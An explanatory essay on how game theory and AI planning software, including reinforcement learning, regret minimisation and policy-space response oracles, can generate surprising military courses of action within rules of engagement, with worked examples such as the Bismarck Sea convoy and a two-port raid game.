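# Game theory in AI-driven military planning, and how surprising tactics can stay within the rules of engagement

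## Courses of action, rules of engagement and learning machines

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It applies to military planning because a plan that would work against a passive enemy can fail against one who anticipates it. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with planning. The software drafts plans and simulates the enemy's responses, and it may find tactics that no officer on the staff would have proposed. These forces also fight under rules of engagement, which are orders from a competent authority about when, where, against whom and how they may use force. A commander who intends to obey these orders must reject any tactic that breaks them, even one that would win the battle.

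### How a staff makes a plan

In an invented example, a battalion must secure a bridge before dawn so that a relief convoy can cross the river. The commander plans the operation with a staff of officers responsible for areas such as intelligence, operations and supply. They work through a fixed sequence that the US Army calls the military decision-making process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook for staffs gives the steps in this order: receive the mission, analyse it, develop courses of action, test them, compare them, get the commander's approval for one, and write the orders. Other armies divide the work differently. Vestner (2023), in *From Strategy to Orders*, lists six steps for the Canadian forces, though the order of work is much the same.

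Early in planning, the commander gives the staff a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about. This statement, called the commander's intent, guides choices that the orders do not settle. If the intent is to get a convoy across a river and the enemy destroys the bridge, a company commander who secures a usable ford instead has acted within that intent.

A course of action is one candidate plan for the mission, stating who does what, where, when and to what end. The battalion's staff might write three. The battalion could drive straight up the main road in the dark, cross upstream by boat and come at the bridge from the far bank, or stage a noisy feint at the ford and take the bridge once the defenders have moved. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* includes two tests for these plans: they must differ from one another,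 and each must cover all the tasks. A tired staff can easily fail the first by producing one plan it likes and two weak variations on it, which leaves the commander with no real choice.

The staff then wargames each course of action through cycles of action, reaction and counteraction, a pattern that the Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* traces to US joint doctrine. In the feint plan, the action is the noise at the ford. The officer playing the enemy, usually the intelligence officer, might react by sending the reserve there, as the planners hope. A better player would keep the reserve where it is and prepare to blow up the bridge. The staff's counteraction is to amend the plan so that engineers go ahead to cut the demolition wires. NATO considers three elements essential to any wargame: players who make decisions, friction that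 gets in their way, and feedback on how their decisions turned out.

The staff finishes with a set of amended plans and prepared alternatives in case events take another turn. It compares the plans against criteria the commander has approved, and the commander picks one, changes one or orders more work. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a November 2023 handbook written to correct poor habits seen in exercises, treats the commander's personal involvement as necessary for the process to work.

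An older edition of US joint planning doctrine, reproduced in the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *M444 Advance Sheet*, opens with Napoleon's advice that "it is requisite to foresee everything the enemy may do". No staff can do this because, as Vestner points out, time and labour limit how many options people explore. A staff with one night to plan will test a handful of its own ideas against a handful of enemy replies, and may never consider the course of action the enemy actually chooses.

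### Where software enters

Software can help planners consider more courses of action. Vestner describes a US Army program from the early 2000s that took a rough sketch of a course of action (goals, main actions and their order), developed it into a detailed plan and tested its feasibility. Newer tools also write the sketch. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Instructors and students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College have also tried language models in the wargaming step. The Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) presents that experiment as a way to make the analysis faster, deeper and more rigorous, and as a model for the wider army. However, mistakes do little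 harm at a staff college, and faster wargaming is an improvement only if the simulated enemy behaves realistically.

In all of these uses, the software proposes or tests, and a person decides. Vestner doubts that this division will stay so clear. Commanders may be unable to retrace how a powerful system reached its plan. They may also receive more plans than they can read, and if a second system picks out the "relevant" ones, it has made part of the decision.

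Gallitelli, an Italian army major, worries instead about how plans are scored. A program that ranks plans needs a score. During the Vietnam War the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and the figure was a poor guide to the enemy's will to go on. Gallitelli cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure. The example counts only against that one measure, and Gallitelli accepts that force ratios and casualty estimates have their uses. But it is a fair warning about any planning program that relentlessly optimizes a score.

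### What rules of engagement are

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known public guide to the subject. Its four drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and US forces. In their account, rules of engagement authorise or limit the use of force, the positioning of forces and the use of particular capabilities. Some nations treat them as guidance and others as lawful commands. They do not assign missions or give tactical instructions. The rules would therefore settle whether the battalion at the river may fire warning shots, detain people, jam radios or enter a neighbouring country, while the commander would decide whether to attack from the left or the right.

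National authorities issue the rules of engagement, or the governing body of an international organisation such as the United Nations issues them with the agreement of the participating nations. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules. Operations staff usually draft the rules alongside the planning, with help from legal advisers. The US military's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) asks lawyers to learn about weapons and the planning process, and operators to learn the law, so that the two "speak the same language".

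Drafting the rules is fairly mechanical. Cole and colleagues provide a long list of numbered rules with blanks to fill in. Rule 23 A prohibits warning shots, 23 D permits them, and 23 B permits them only near elements that the drafter names. The rules for every mission must cover certain subjects, including self-defence. The drafters add rules suited to the environment and the task, then check whether the whole set would let the force carry out its mission. If it would not, they must fix the shortfall before seeking approval.

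Rules of engagement are based on the law of armed conflict, national policy and the needs of the mission. The law of armed conflict, the body of international law that governs fighting, sets the outer limit. Under its principle of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under its principle of proportionality, they may not attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. National policy can be stricter than the law. A government may forbid any attack in which it can foresee harm to civilians, even where the law would permit some. The rules also depend on the mission, since a force sent to evacuate embassy staff needs different permissions from one sent to defeat an armoured division.

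Commanders may tighten the rules of engagement they receive, but they cannot authorise their forces to exceed them. A commander who finds the rules unclear or too narrow must ask higher authority to change them. Drafters can also include a rule that applies only once a named commander activates it for a particular case, period or area, so the same action by the same unit may be forbidden one day and permitted the next.

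### Permissive and restrictive rules

Systems of rules of engagement differ in how they treat measures that the rules do not address. Cole and colleagues take what they call a restrictive approach, in which commanders must assume that they have no authority for such measures except in self-defence or when exercising ordinary rights of navigation and overflight.

US forces abroad start from the opposite default. In answer to a freedom-of-information request, the US Department of Defense (2023) released a partly censored copy of its June 2005 standing rules of engagement. These rules are "permissive in nature", so commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission unless a supplementary measure restricts it or it needs approval from higher up. For most work inside the United States, such as helping civil authorities or guarding bases, the same document instead requires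 the Secretary of Defense's permission for weapons and tactics that the rules have not approved.

Suppose the battalion's rules don't mention jamming, and jamming the defenders' radios would make the feint at the ford far more convincing. Under the restrictive approach the commander needs permission before jamming, whereas under the US approach abroad the commander may jam if it is lawful in the circumstances and no higher authority has reserved the decision. This difference affects unusual tactics more often than ordinary ones, because people write rules for the situations they expect. But Cole and colleagues leave the tactical use of approved rules to command judgement, so even under restrictive rules a commander who has permission for each measure in a plan may combine them in a way that nobody has tried.

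The law of armed conflict applies under either default. Cole and colleagues state that rules of engagement must never permit targeting that is inconsistent with that law, and that a government's policy direction cannot supply a legal authority that does not exist. The US instruction sets the same limit with the word "lawful", and it binds US forces to the law of armed conflict in any armed conflict, however lawyers classify it. A feint is generally a lawful ruse, but feigning surrender in order to kill is perfidy, which no rule of engagement can permit.

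These public texts are not new. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* still used the 2005 instruction to teach US military lawyers. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law was still presenting its 2009 edition of the Sanremo handbook in 2025, although the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a more recent guide with the same purpose. Governments generally classify the rules for actual operations, so public discussion relies on standing rules and templates like these.

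### Terms that need judgement

A program could look up some rules in a table, but others depend on terms that somebody has to interpret on the spot. The two most difficult are "hostile act" and "hostile intent", either of which gives a unit the right to use force in self-defence.

The US instruction defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated persons or property. This includes force used directly to impede the forces' mission. Cole and colleagues use the term for an attack, and cover the use of force against interference with the mission in a separate rule that the authorities may or may not grant. Two allies facing the same scuffle at a bridge could therefore have different permissions to use force.

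Hostile intent is harder to judge because it concerns something that has not happened yet. The US definition is the threat of imminent use of force, and the instruction adds that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Cole and colleagues write that the threat must show both capability and intention, and that a force must hold a reasonable belief based on all the facts known at the time. They list signs such as aiming weapons, closing to within firing range or illuminating a target with radar, but warn that no checklist can decide whether intent is hostile. They also list using fire-control radar among the steps a force may take to find out what another force intends, so the other force can mistake that step for the start of an attack.

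When the proper authority declares a force hostile, some of the difficulty disappears because US troops no longer have to wait for a hostile act or hostile intent before engaging it. They must still correctly identify its members, and the rest of the law still applies.

A planned attack calls for a similar mixture of lookup and judgement. Cole and colleagues offer a model checklist of eleven steps. It begins with whether the unit has authority to attack and whether the target is on a no-strike or restricted list, both of which can be looked up. Later steps require someone to judge whether another target would bring the same advantage with less risk to civilians, and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The final step permits the attack but requires reassessment if circumstances change, so a plan that passed every test may fail one a few hours later.

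### Machines that learn by playing

Much of the software that could surprise a staff comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of the situation, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that scores what followed. Training makes the program more likely to repeat choices that led to more reward over time. This produces a learned policy, the rule the software uses to pick an action in each situation it observes. In a simulation of the battalion's problem, the situation might be the known positions of both sides, an action might be to move a company or open fire, and the reward might be one point if the convoy crosses and zero if it does not.

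The program also needs an opponent to practise against. In self-play, it improves by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. When one side finds a tactic that works, the other side gains by learning to defeat it, so the opposition gets harder as the program improves. The program does not need examples of how officers usually fight, so its tactics need not resemble theirs, and it can try far more of them than a staff could in one night.

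The software also doesn't take account of orders that its designers left out. The reward above depends on getting a convoy to the far bank, and warning shots, borders and civilians don't affect it. Designers can build in such limits, for instance with an action mask, which removes forbidden actions from the list before the software chooses. How well that works depends on how much of the rules they can turn into a list, and "hostile intent" is hard to express that way.

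Suppose that after millions of simulated nights the software recommends driving the battalion's empty trucks up and down the wrong bank of the river with their headlights on. No one on the staff had thought of this or can quite explain why it wins. The commander has to judge whether it would work outside the simulation, and also has to answer for whether it is allowed, perhaps within the hour and under rules of engagement that were written without such a plan in mind.

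## How a military problem is written as a game

Before software can look for a good plan at the river, somebody has to write the battle down as a game. In mathematics, a game is a set of rules stating who takes part, what each side can do and know, and how good each result is for each side. The rules have to treat the enemy as someone who makes choices. *Reconciling Strategic Studies…with Itself* (Blanken, 2012) separates uncertainty due to chance, such as trucks breaking down, from uncertainty due to an opponent with aims. A slot machine involves only chance, noughts and crosses only an opponent, and poker both. Records of past breakdowns will help a supply officer decide how many spare trucks to send to the river. Records of where the enemy's reserve went in past battles help less, because the enemy commander knows that history too and can do something else.

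### The parts of a game

*The Use of Game Theory at the Operational Level* (Lunde, 2020) explains the basic vocabulary to US Army staff officers. A game has at least two players, each with at least two options, and the players' choices together determine the result. At the river, the players are the battalion and the defenders. The nearby villagers could also be players, but a modeller who leaves them out in effect treats them as part of the terrain.

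A player's action space is the set of choices available to that player in a given situation. Information is what the player knows when choosing. For example, the defenders can hear engines at the ford without knowing whether the noise is a feint. Lunde adds the common assumption that players have full information about the game itself, meaning that each knows both sides' options and values. This is a strong assumption to make about an enemy, even though it doesn't require either side to know the other's next move.

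A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation the player might observe. "Rush the bridge if their reserve leaves for the ford, and cross upstream if it stays" is a strategy. If the staff can tell apart three enemy moves and has four possible replies to each, it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 strategies, and another round of moves makes the number far larger. Real operations have too many strategies to list in a table, so planning software relies on search algorithms, but small cases show what those algorithms are meant to find.

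Finally, each player gets a payoff, a number that measures how good a result is for that player. When chance affects the result, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so a single number can represent both payoffs, with one player trying to maximize it and the other trying to minimize it.

### Two routes through the Bismarck Sea

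The standard military example comes from *Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954), which analyses two battle decisions of the Second World War. Early in 1943 the Japanese had to ship troops from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae in New Guinea. The convoy could sail north or south of the island. General George Kenney, the Allied air commander, had to decide which side to concentrate the search on.

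The payoff is the number of days Allied aircraft can bomb the convoy. Bainbridge (2016) explains the numbers in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*. Either route took three days. On the northern route a storm would hide the ships for the first day. If the Allies guarded the wrong side, they would lose a day moving their aircraft.

| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Allies search north | 2 days | 2 days |
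| Allies search south | 1 day | 3 days |

Kenney can compare the worst case in each row. Searching north yields two days of bombing whatever the convoy does, while searching south might yield only one. Game theorists call the larger of these minimums, two days, the maximin, which is the best result a player can guarantee. The Japanese commander wants as few days of bombing as possible, so he compares the worst case in each column. He faces at most two days on the northern route and three on the southern, so the northern route has the better worst case.

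Both calculations lead to the same cell, in which the Allies search north, the convoy sails north, and the bombing lasts two days. This pair of choices is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Kenney would lose a day of bombing if he alone switched to the south, and the convoy would still be bombed for two days if it alone switched.

The Japanese could have reached their answer more simply by noticing that the northern passage dominates the southern one: it is never worse for them and is sometimes better. The Allies have no dominant choice, because the better side to search depends on where the convoy goes. Bainbridge adds up the days in each row, gets four both times, and concludes that the Allies cannot choose until they have worked out the Japanese decision. But adding up a row assumes that the convoy is equally likely to take either route. The Allies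 can distinguish between the two searches by comparing their worst cases.

Both sides did choose north, and Allied aircraft and torpedo boats sank every transport and half of the escorting destroyers. An equilibrium can still be a disaster for one of the players. If the Japanese sailed, two days was the lowest limit on bombing that they could guarantee. The table left out the option of keeping the troops in port, and after the battle the Japanese high command decided to attempt no more landings at Lae.

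The agreement with history is weak evidence that either commander reasoned this way. With two options on each side, two coin tosses would have matched the real choices one time in four. The Japanese also hoped that going north would make the Allies think the convoy was bound for Madang, further up the coast, and the table leaves this reason out.

### Planning against what the enemy can do

Haywood used the case to examine US military doctrine, which told a commander to select the course of action with the greatest promise of success in view of the enemy's capabilities. A staff that follows this doctrine builds something close to a game matrix. It lists its own courses of action and the enemy's, judges how each pair would turn out, and prefers the plan that does best against the enemy's most damaging reply, which is the maximin rule. A staff wargame, played as action, reaction and counteraction,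 produces much of the same information, though usually for only a few of the matrix's cells.

Haywood called the doctrine conservative. A commander who picks a definite plan by its worst case acts as though the enemy will discover the plan before answering it. In the Bismarck Sea the Allies lose nothing by this caution, because the maximin plan is also part of an equilibrium. A bolder commander could still bet on what the enemy intends. Searching south would gain the Allies a day if the convoy went south and lose them a day if it went north, so the bet gains time on average only if the southern route is more likely than not. Haywood thought game theory was useful here because it lets a commander work out the risk of departing from the doctrine.

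Later revelations weakened Haywood's other case, the defeat of the German Seventh Army near Avranches in 1944. Historians had attributed the defeat to the American commander's foresight. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, reports that this account was fabricated to hide the fact that the Allies had intercepted Hitler's message to the German general. A later article, *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, also finds that facts revealed long afterwards bear on the core of Haywood's paper. Maximin is a rule for commanders who don't know what the enemy will do, so a commander who does know should instead play the best response, the strategy that does best against that particular enemy choice.

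### When the best plan is a random one

In many games, the two sides' worst-case calculations lead to different cells. For example, an attacker can raid port A or port B, and a defender has enough boats to guard only one. The attacker gains 4 by raiding A unguarded, 2 by raiding B unguarded, and nothing by raiding a guarded port. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

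| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker raids A | 0 | 4 |
| Attacker raids B | 2 | 0 |

If the defender always guards A, the attacker goes to B and gains 2. If the defender moves the boats to B, the attacker goes to A and gains 4. For any pair of fixed choices, one side has a reason to switch. The solution is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

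Let the defender guard A with probability g. A raid on A succeeds when the boats are at B, so it gains 4(1 − g) on average. A raid on B gains 2g. The attacker will take whichever is larger, and the defender does best by making the two equal:

4(1 − g) = 2g, so g = 2/3.

The attacker then expects 4/3 from either port. By the same reasoning, the attacker's best mixture is to raid A one time in three. A is worth twice as much as B, but the attacker raids it less often because the defender usually guards it. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a solution of this kind. There is one value, here 4/3, that the attacker can secure on average and the defender can keep the attacker from exceeding on average.

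The value of the game is a baseline for measuring how bad any other strategy is. A strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent could gain, relative to that value, by playing the best response to it.

| How often the defender guards A | Attacker's best target | Attacker's average gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | B | 2 | 2/3 |
| Half the time | A | 2 | 2/3 |
| Two-thirds of the time | Either | 4/3 | 0 |
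| Never | A | 4 | 8/3 |

Tossing a fair coin is just as exploitable as always guarding A, because unpredictability helps only when the probabilities suit the stakes. An exploitability of zero means only that the attacker can't do better by studying the defender's habits. The defender still isn't safe, since the attacker gains 4/3 on average and may gain 4 on a given night.

Soldiers have arrived at mixed strategies on their own. O'Neill describes British officers escorting convoys in Malaya, where insurgents might storm the column or snipe at it, and each threat called for a different formation. To choose the formation each day, the officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand and a comrade picked a hand. This made the choice unpredictable, but it gave the two formations equal odds, which is optimal only for some payoffs.

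The advice to choose a plan at random may be harder to accept for a battalion that will attack a bridge once than for a convoy escort that goes out daily. Random choice guarantees only an average result, and a commander whose randomly chosen plan ends in defeat still has to explain it. But an enemy who has studied the army's manuals can predict a "best" plan even the first time the army uses it, and choosing at random protects against that.

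### Patrols that only the schedule can predict

Security forces have used this arithmetic regularly. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols with a program called ARMOR. In 2011 the US Coast Guard began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston with a related program, PROTECT. A research group led by Milind Tambe at the University of Southern California developed both programs.

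The programs treat the problem as a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. The defender leads by committing to a set of probabilities. The attacker follows, perhaps after weeks of watching, and chooses a target knowing those probabilities but not which option will be drawn that day. In the two-port game this knowledge doesn't help the attacker, because both ports yield 4/3. In games that are not zero-sum, moving first can help the defender, who can choose probabilities that steer the attacker towards a less harmful target.

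Both programs randomise only over schedules that the service is willing to run. A PROTECT patrol has to start and end at the base, fit within a time limit and carry out approved activities in each area it visits. The airport police could require or rule out a checkpoint at a particular time. The selected schedule may surprise an attacker, and even the officer who reads it that morning, but it cannot include a patrol that nobody had approved.

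There is better evidence that these programs produce good schedules than that they prevent attacks. Attacks on airports and ports are too rare for a before-and-after count to mean much. ARMOR's schedules beat evenly random ones in its developers' own model, as expected, because the same payoffs had produced the schedules. The developers also compared patrols in Boston before and after PROTECT was introduced, and found that the old ones had a pattern an observer could learn. A Coast Guard team playing the attackers judged that deterrence had improved. The patrol comparison is useful evidence about predictability, but the judgement about deterrence came from within the service that used the program.

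### Turning intent into a number

The two-port game came with its payoffs, but in the river example the modeller has to derive them from the commander's intent. Awarding one point for getting the convoy across stays close to that intent. A careless modeller might instead award the point for holding the bridge at dawn, and a company commander who secured the ford would then score nothing, even if the convoy crossed there.

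Even with the better score, a crossing in which forty people die counts the same as one in which nobody dies. Designers usually subtract points for casualties, delay or damage, and each penalty sets an exchange rate between that loss and the success of the mission. If a crossing is worth 100 points and each death subtracts one, the software will prefer a guaranteed crossing with 99 deaths to a failed mission with none. Few commanders would sign an order that stated this trade, but they might well approve the weights that produce it. If breaking a rule also just subtracts points, the software will prefer to break it whenever the gain is large enough, so designers may prefer to remove forbidden actions from the game.

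*Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (Cantwell, 2003) gives staffs a ten-step method that uses rankings instead of weights. Cantwell, a US Army officer, applies it to the Tannenberg campaign of 1914, with four courses of action for the Germans and six for the Russians. The staff judges whether each of the 24 pairings would be a win, a draw or a loss for the Germans, then ranks them all from best (24 points) to worst (1 point). The computer's solution to the resulting game is for the Germans to withdraw and defend along the Vistula river with probability 92.3 percent, and attack in the north with probability 7.7 percent.

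The decimals are more precise than a ranking can support. A ranking shows which result is better but not by how much, and the probabilities in a mixed strategy depend on the size of the difference. In the two-port game, raising the value of port A from 4 to 8 leaves the ranking of the results unchanged, yet the defender should now guard A four-fifths of the time instead of two-thirds. Cantwell's method in effect treats the step from 9 points to 10 as equal to the step from 23 to 24. Dominance and the choice of the best worst case among fixed plans avoid this problem because they depend only on the order. Cantwell's finding that a defence along the Vistula dominates two of the other three German plans therefore holds under any change of scale that keeps the ranking.

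A payoff is also less flexible than the commander's intent. If refugees fill the bridge at midnight, an officer can reconsider the plan in light of the operation's purpose, but software keeps maximising the payoff its designers chose beforehand.

### Doubts about the model

The physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who had organised British operational research during the Second World War, thought that game theory's influence had been almost wholly harmful. O'Neill quotes his argument that investors and card players would have adopted the theory if it were any use, so it must be useless for the harder problems of war. Programs built on game theory have since beaten professionals at poker, which weakens the point about card players, but the military record gives Blackett more support. O'Neill concludes that the theory probably never directed a real decision in the Battle of the Atlantic, although one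 writer credited a game about submarine patrols with a decisive part in winning it.

O'Neill's best example of influence is a secret US Air Force study that General Glenn Kent completed in 1964. It used a leader-follower model in which the defender places anti-missile interceptors and the attacker, knowing where they are, allocates warheads. Kent's group found that an enemy could cancel out a large anti-missile system for less than it cost to build, which strengthened the case for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. The model's assumption that the attacker also knows the defender's firing plan was doubtful, but the study addressed a question that officials were asking.

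A more specific complaint is that war is rarely zero-sum. Cantwell cites the 1991 Gulf War, after which the coalition said it had met all its objectives while Iraq's government counted its own survival as a victory. At the river, the defenders may want to keep the bridge for a counterattack. A zero-sum model still scores its demolition as a gain for them because it hurts the battalion, so the planner may commit engineers to counter a demolition the enemy would prefer to avoid.

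Cantwell replies that the assumption holds better at the tactical level, where one side's loss directly benefits the other. This is reasonable for aircraft hunting a convoy, but less so for two patrols that would both rather not start a fight. When the assumption fails, maximin still guarantees the planner a minimum result. That minimum depends only on the planner's own payoffs and what the enemy can do, so an enemy with unexpected aims can't push the result below it. But maximin no longer reliably predicts the enemy's behaviour, and it doesn't account for threats, promises or shared interests.

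In the preface to a new edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalls that he had hoped to make elementary theory about bargaining and conflict useful to people with practical problems, but says that most game theorists had stayed at the mathematical frontier. Modellers can represent shared interests by giving each side its own payoff in every cell of the payoff table. Such a game may have several equilibria that suit the players very differently, and a commander can no longer tell from the calculation alone which to expect.

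The planner also has to guess what the enemy wants. Cantwell warns against mirror imaging, in which planners project their own habits onto an opponent, and against calling enemies irrational because they hold different values. Planning against capabilities is meant to avoid this problem, since a plan that covers everything the enemy can do also covers whatever the enemy intends. But Cantwell concedes that commanders seldom have enough forces to cover every possibility. Mirror imaging can also distort estimates of capability. Allied air planners left the German electrical grid alone because they wrongly assumed that it had as much spare capacity as the American one.

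Game theory does not require a rational enemy. O'Neill points out that in an early model by Schelling, each side worries that the other will attack irrationally. PROTECT's designers assumed an attacker who usually picks the better target but makes mistakes. In both cases, the modeller still has to find out or assume what the enemy wants.

Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, argue that inferring an enemy's motives and detecting deception take more than game theory. Their evidence includes CADET, an Army planning tool that followed each action with a stock enemy reaction and a counteraction. Nine officers rated its plans about the same as those of human staffs (4.2 versus 4.4 out of 10) and never criticized them for neglecting the enemy. Yet CADET did not compare alternative enemy moves or reason about deception, so its apparent foresight was largely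 an illusion. A plan can therefore satisfy experienced readers without having been tested against a thinking opponent.

Escalation and politics are even harder to score. In 1959 analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked their colleagues to estimate how the Soviet Union would value various outcomes of a nuclear war. According to O'Neill, the finished report left out some payoffs, including the one for an American surrender. Cantwell's Tannenberg table also leaves something out. It covers physical effects on the two armies but not the political pressure that made a withdrawal to the Vistula extremely undesirable for Germany. To address this, Cantwell solves the full table instead of a version with the dominated plans removed, but both versions omit the political pressure and give the same answer.

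In the method's defense, a staff without a matrix also has to weigh politics, and may do so without noticing. A written payoff at least gives others something to challenge. According to the Army manual that Cantwell cites, staffs too often present "subjective conclusions" as "objective results of quantifiable analysis", and a table of numbers can make that worse unless someone varies the numbers. In the Tannenberg case, this takes only a minute. Withdrawing has the best worst case, at 9 points, followed by defending in place, at 4. If political damage takes six points off every result of withdrawing, its worst case falls to 3, and the cautious choice becomes defending in place on the frontier.

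## How software searches for plans against a thinking opponent

The Tannenberg table had 24 cells, few enough for officers to judge each one by hand. But a staff with four options at each of 20 decision points has 4²⁰ strategies, more than a trillion, and the enemy has its own list. No computer can fill in a payoff table of that size, so planning software has to approximate an equilibrium without writing out the whole game. One method improves a strategy decision by decision, and another builds a short list of good strategies for each side.

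### Learning from regret

The programs that beat professionals at poker used counterfactual regret minimisation. After each round of a game, a player works out how much more each available action would have earned than the one chosen, and adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. In the next round, the player chooses only among actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets.

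In the two-port game, an unguarded port A is worth 4 to the attacker and an unguarded port B is worth 2. Suppose both sides begin by tossing a coin, so the attacker gains 1.5 on average. Always raiding A would have gained 2 and always raiding B only 1, so the attacker's regret is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The defender would have lost less by always guarding A, so in the second round both sides choose A every time. The attacker gains nothing, while raiding B would have gained 2, so the attacker's total regret is now 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. In the third round the attacker therefore raids B three times in four.

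The two sides keep adjusting to each other like this. Their choices in any one round may be far from equilibrium, but their average choices approach it. Over many rounds, the attacker's average tends towards raiding A one time in three, and the defender's towards guarding A two times in three. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) uses the same method of self-play and averaging to study how two commanders should divide soldiers among several battlefields. The paper describes this method as the basis of most of the best practical game solvers.

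To see why this works, suppose the attacker has gained u per round on average, and neither side's average regret exceeds a small number ε. Then no fixed attack would have gained more than u + ε per round against the defender's average strategy. No fixed defence would have held the attacker's average strategy below u − ε, so the value of the game is at least u − ε. The defender's average strategy's exploitability is therefore at most 2ε. The method guarantees that ε shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many rounds.

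Poker and battles involve a series of decisions, and the players cannot see everything. The program therefore keeps separate regret totals for each situation that a player can recognise. With 20 decision points and four actions at each, it stores 80 totals instead of one for each of a trillion strategies. To measure the regret for a decision partway through a game, it assumes the player tried to reach that point and weights each result by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game there. The regret is called counterfactual because of this assumption.

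Suppose the defenders at the river can hear engines at the ford only if they have posted scouts there. The battalion fakes a crossing at the ford on 30 percent of nights and really crosses there on 10 percent. The defenders score one point if their reserve is in the right place. When they hear engines, sending the reserve to the ford is worth 0.1 and keeping it at the bridge is worth 0.3. If they currently send it, their regret for not keeping it at the bridge is 0.2. The calculation assumes the scouts are posted, even if the defenders seldom post them. In a two-player zero-sum game whose players remember what they have seen and done, reducing regret at every decision point also reduces regret over the whole game.

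### Growing a list of strategies

The second method, policy-space response oracles, starts with a small payoff table and adds strategies to it. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response. Suppose the table for the two-port game begins with one strategy per side, "raid A" and "guard A". The attacker's best response to guarding A is to raid B, so the method adds that strategy to the table. The defender's best response to raiding B is to guard B, so the method adds that too. The solution to the enlarged table is the mixture of one-third and two-thirds. Neither side has a better response outside the table, so the search stops.

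This search ended up listing the whole game, but in a large game most strategies are poor replies to anything a sensible opponent would do, and the lists may stay short. In a battle simulation nobody can look up the best response, so the software trains one by reinforcement learning. Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, applies the method to a swarm of Blue drones attacking a target that Red defends (Blue is the planner's own side by convention). The loop runs as follows:

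1. Play every Blue policy on the list against every Red policy in the simulator, and enter the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table to find the best mixture for each side.
3. Train a new Blue policy against opponents drawn from Red's mixture, and a new Red policy against opponents drawn from Blue's.
4. Add both policies to the lists and repeat.

The second step is a standard calculation called a linear program. Suppose M(i, j) is Blue's average score when its policy i meets Red's policy j. If Blue uses each policy i with probability x(i), its average score against Red's policy j is the sum over i of x(i) M(i, j). The program finds the probabilities that make the lowest of these averages as high as possible, which is the maximin rule again, applied to mixtures of policies.

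With exact best responses, the loop eventually reaches an equilibrium of any finite zero-sum game, because it runs out of strategies to add. But a trained policy is only an approximate best response, and if training misses the reply that would defeat Blue's current mixture, the table will look solved when it isn't. Each turn of the loop also requires new training for both sides, which is slow in a large game.

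Both methods can return only strategies made from actions available in the simulator, but they can combine these actions in ways that no officer has tried.

### Games with more to hide

Poker involves far less hidden information than a battle. In Texas hold'em, an opponent can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, few enough for a program to consider them all. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that the search techniques behind the poker programs require too much computation as the amount of hidden information grows. An earlier industry project spent millions of dollars on computing for Stratego, but its program still fell short of the best human players.

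Their own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Ataraxos learns by playing against itself. In games like this, simple self-play can cycle between strategies, much as the two-port attacker and defender would if each always switched to the best reply to the other's last move. Regularisation dampens the cycle by limiting how far training can push the policy towards whatever is currently winning. The strength of this limit and the size of the policy changes both start large and shrink as training continues. During a match, a separate network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples many guesses, plays candidate moves forward under each, and uses the results to adjust its choice.

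The match gave Niemeijer a fair chance to find weaknesses in the program. It lasted three weeks, he knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned a bonus for every win. Still, 20 games against one person cannot establish that a strategy has low exploitability. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

Programs have overtaken people in similar games. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares that their own pieces occupy or can move to. Obscuro, a program introduced in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), scored 85.1 percent over 1,000 games against the previous best program. Its developers judged it superhuman after matches with people, including the top-ranked player. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026)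 also report superhuman play, in a game where players command armies on a map they can only partly see. Their agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, then beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

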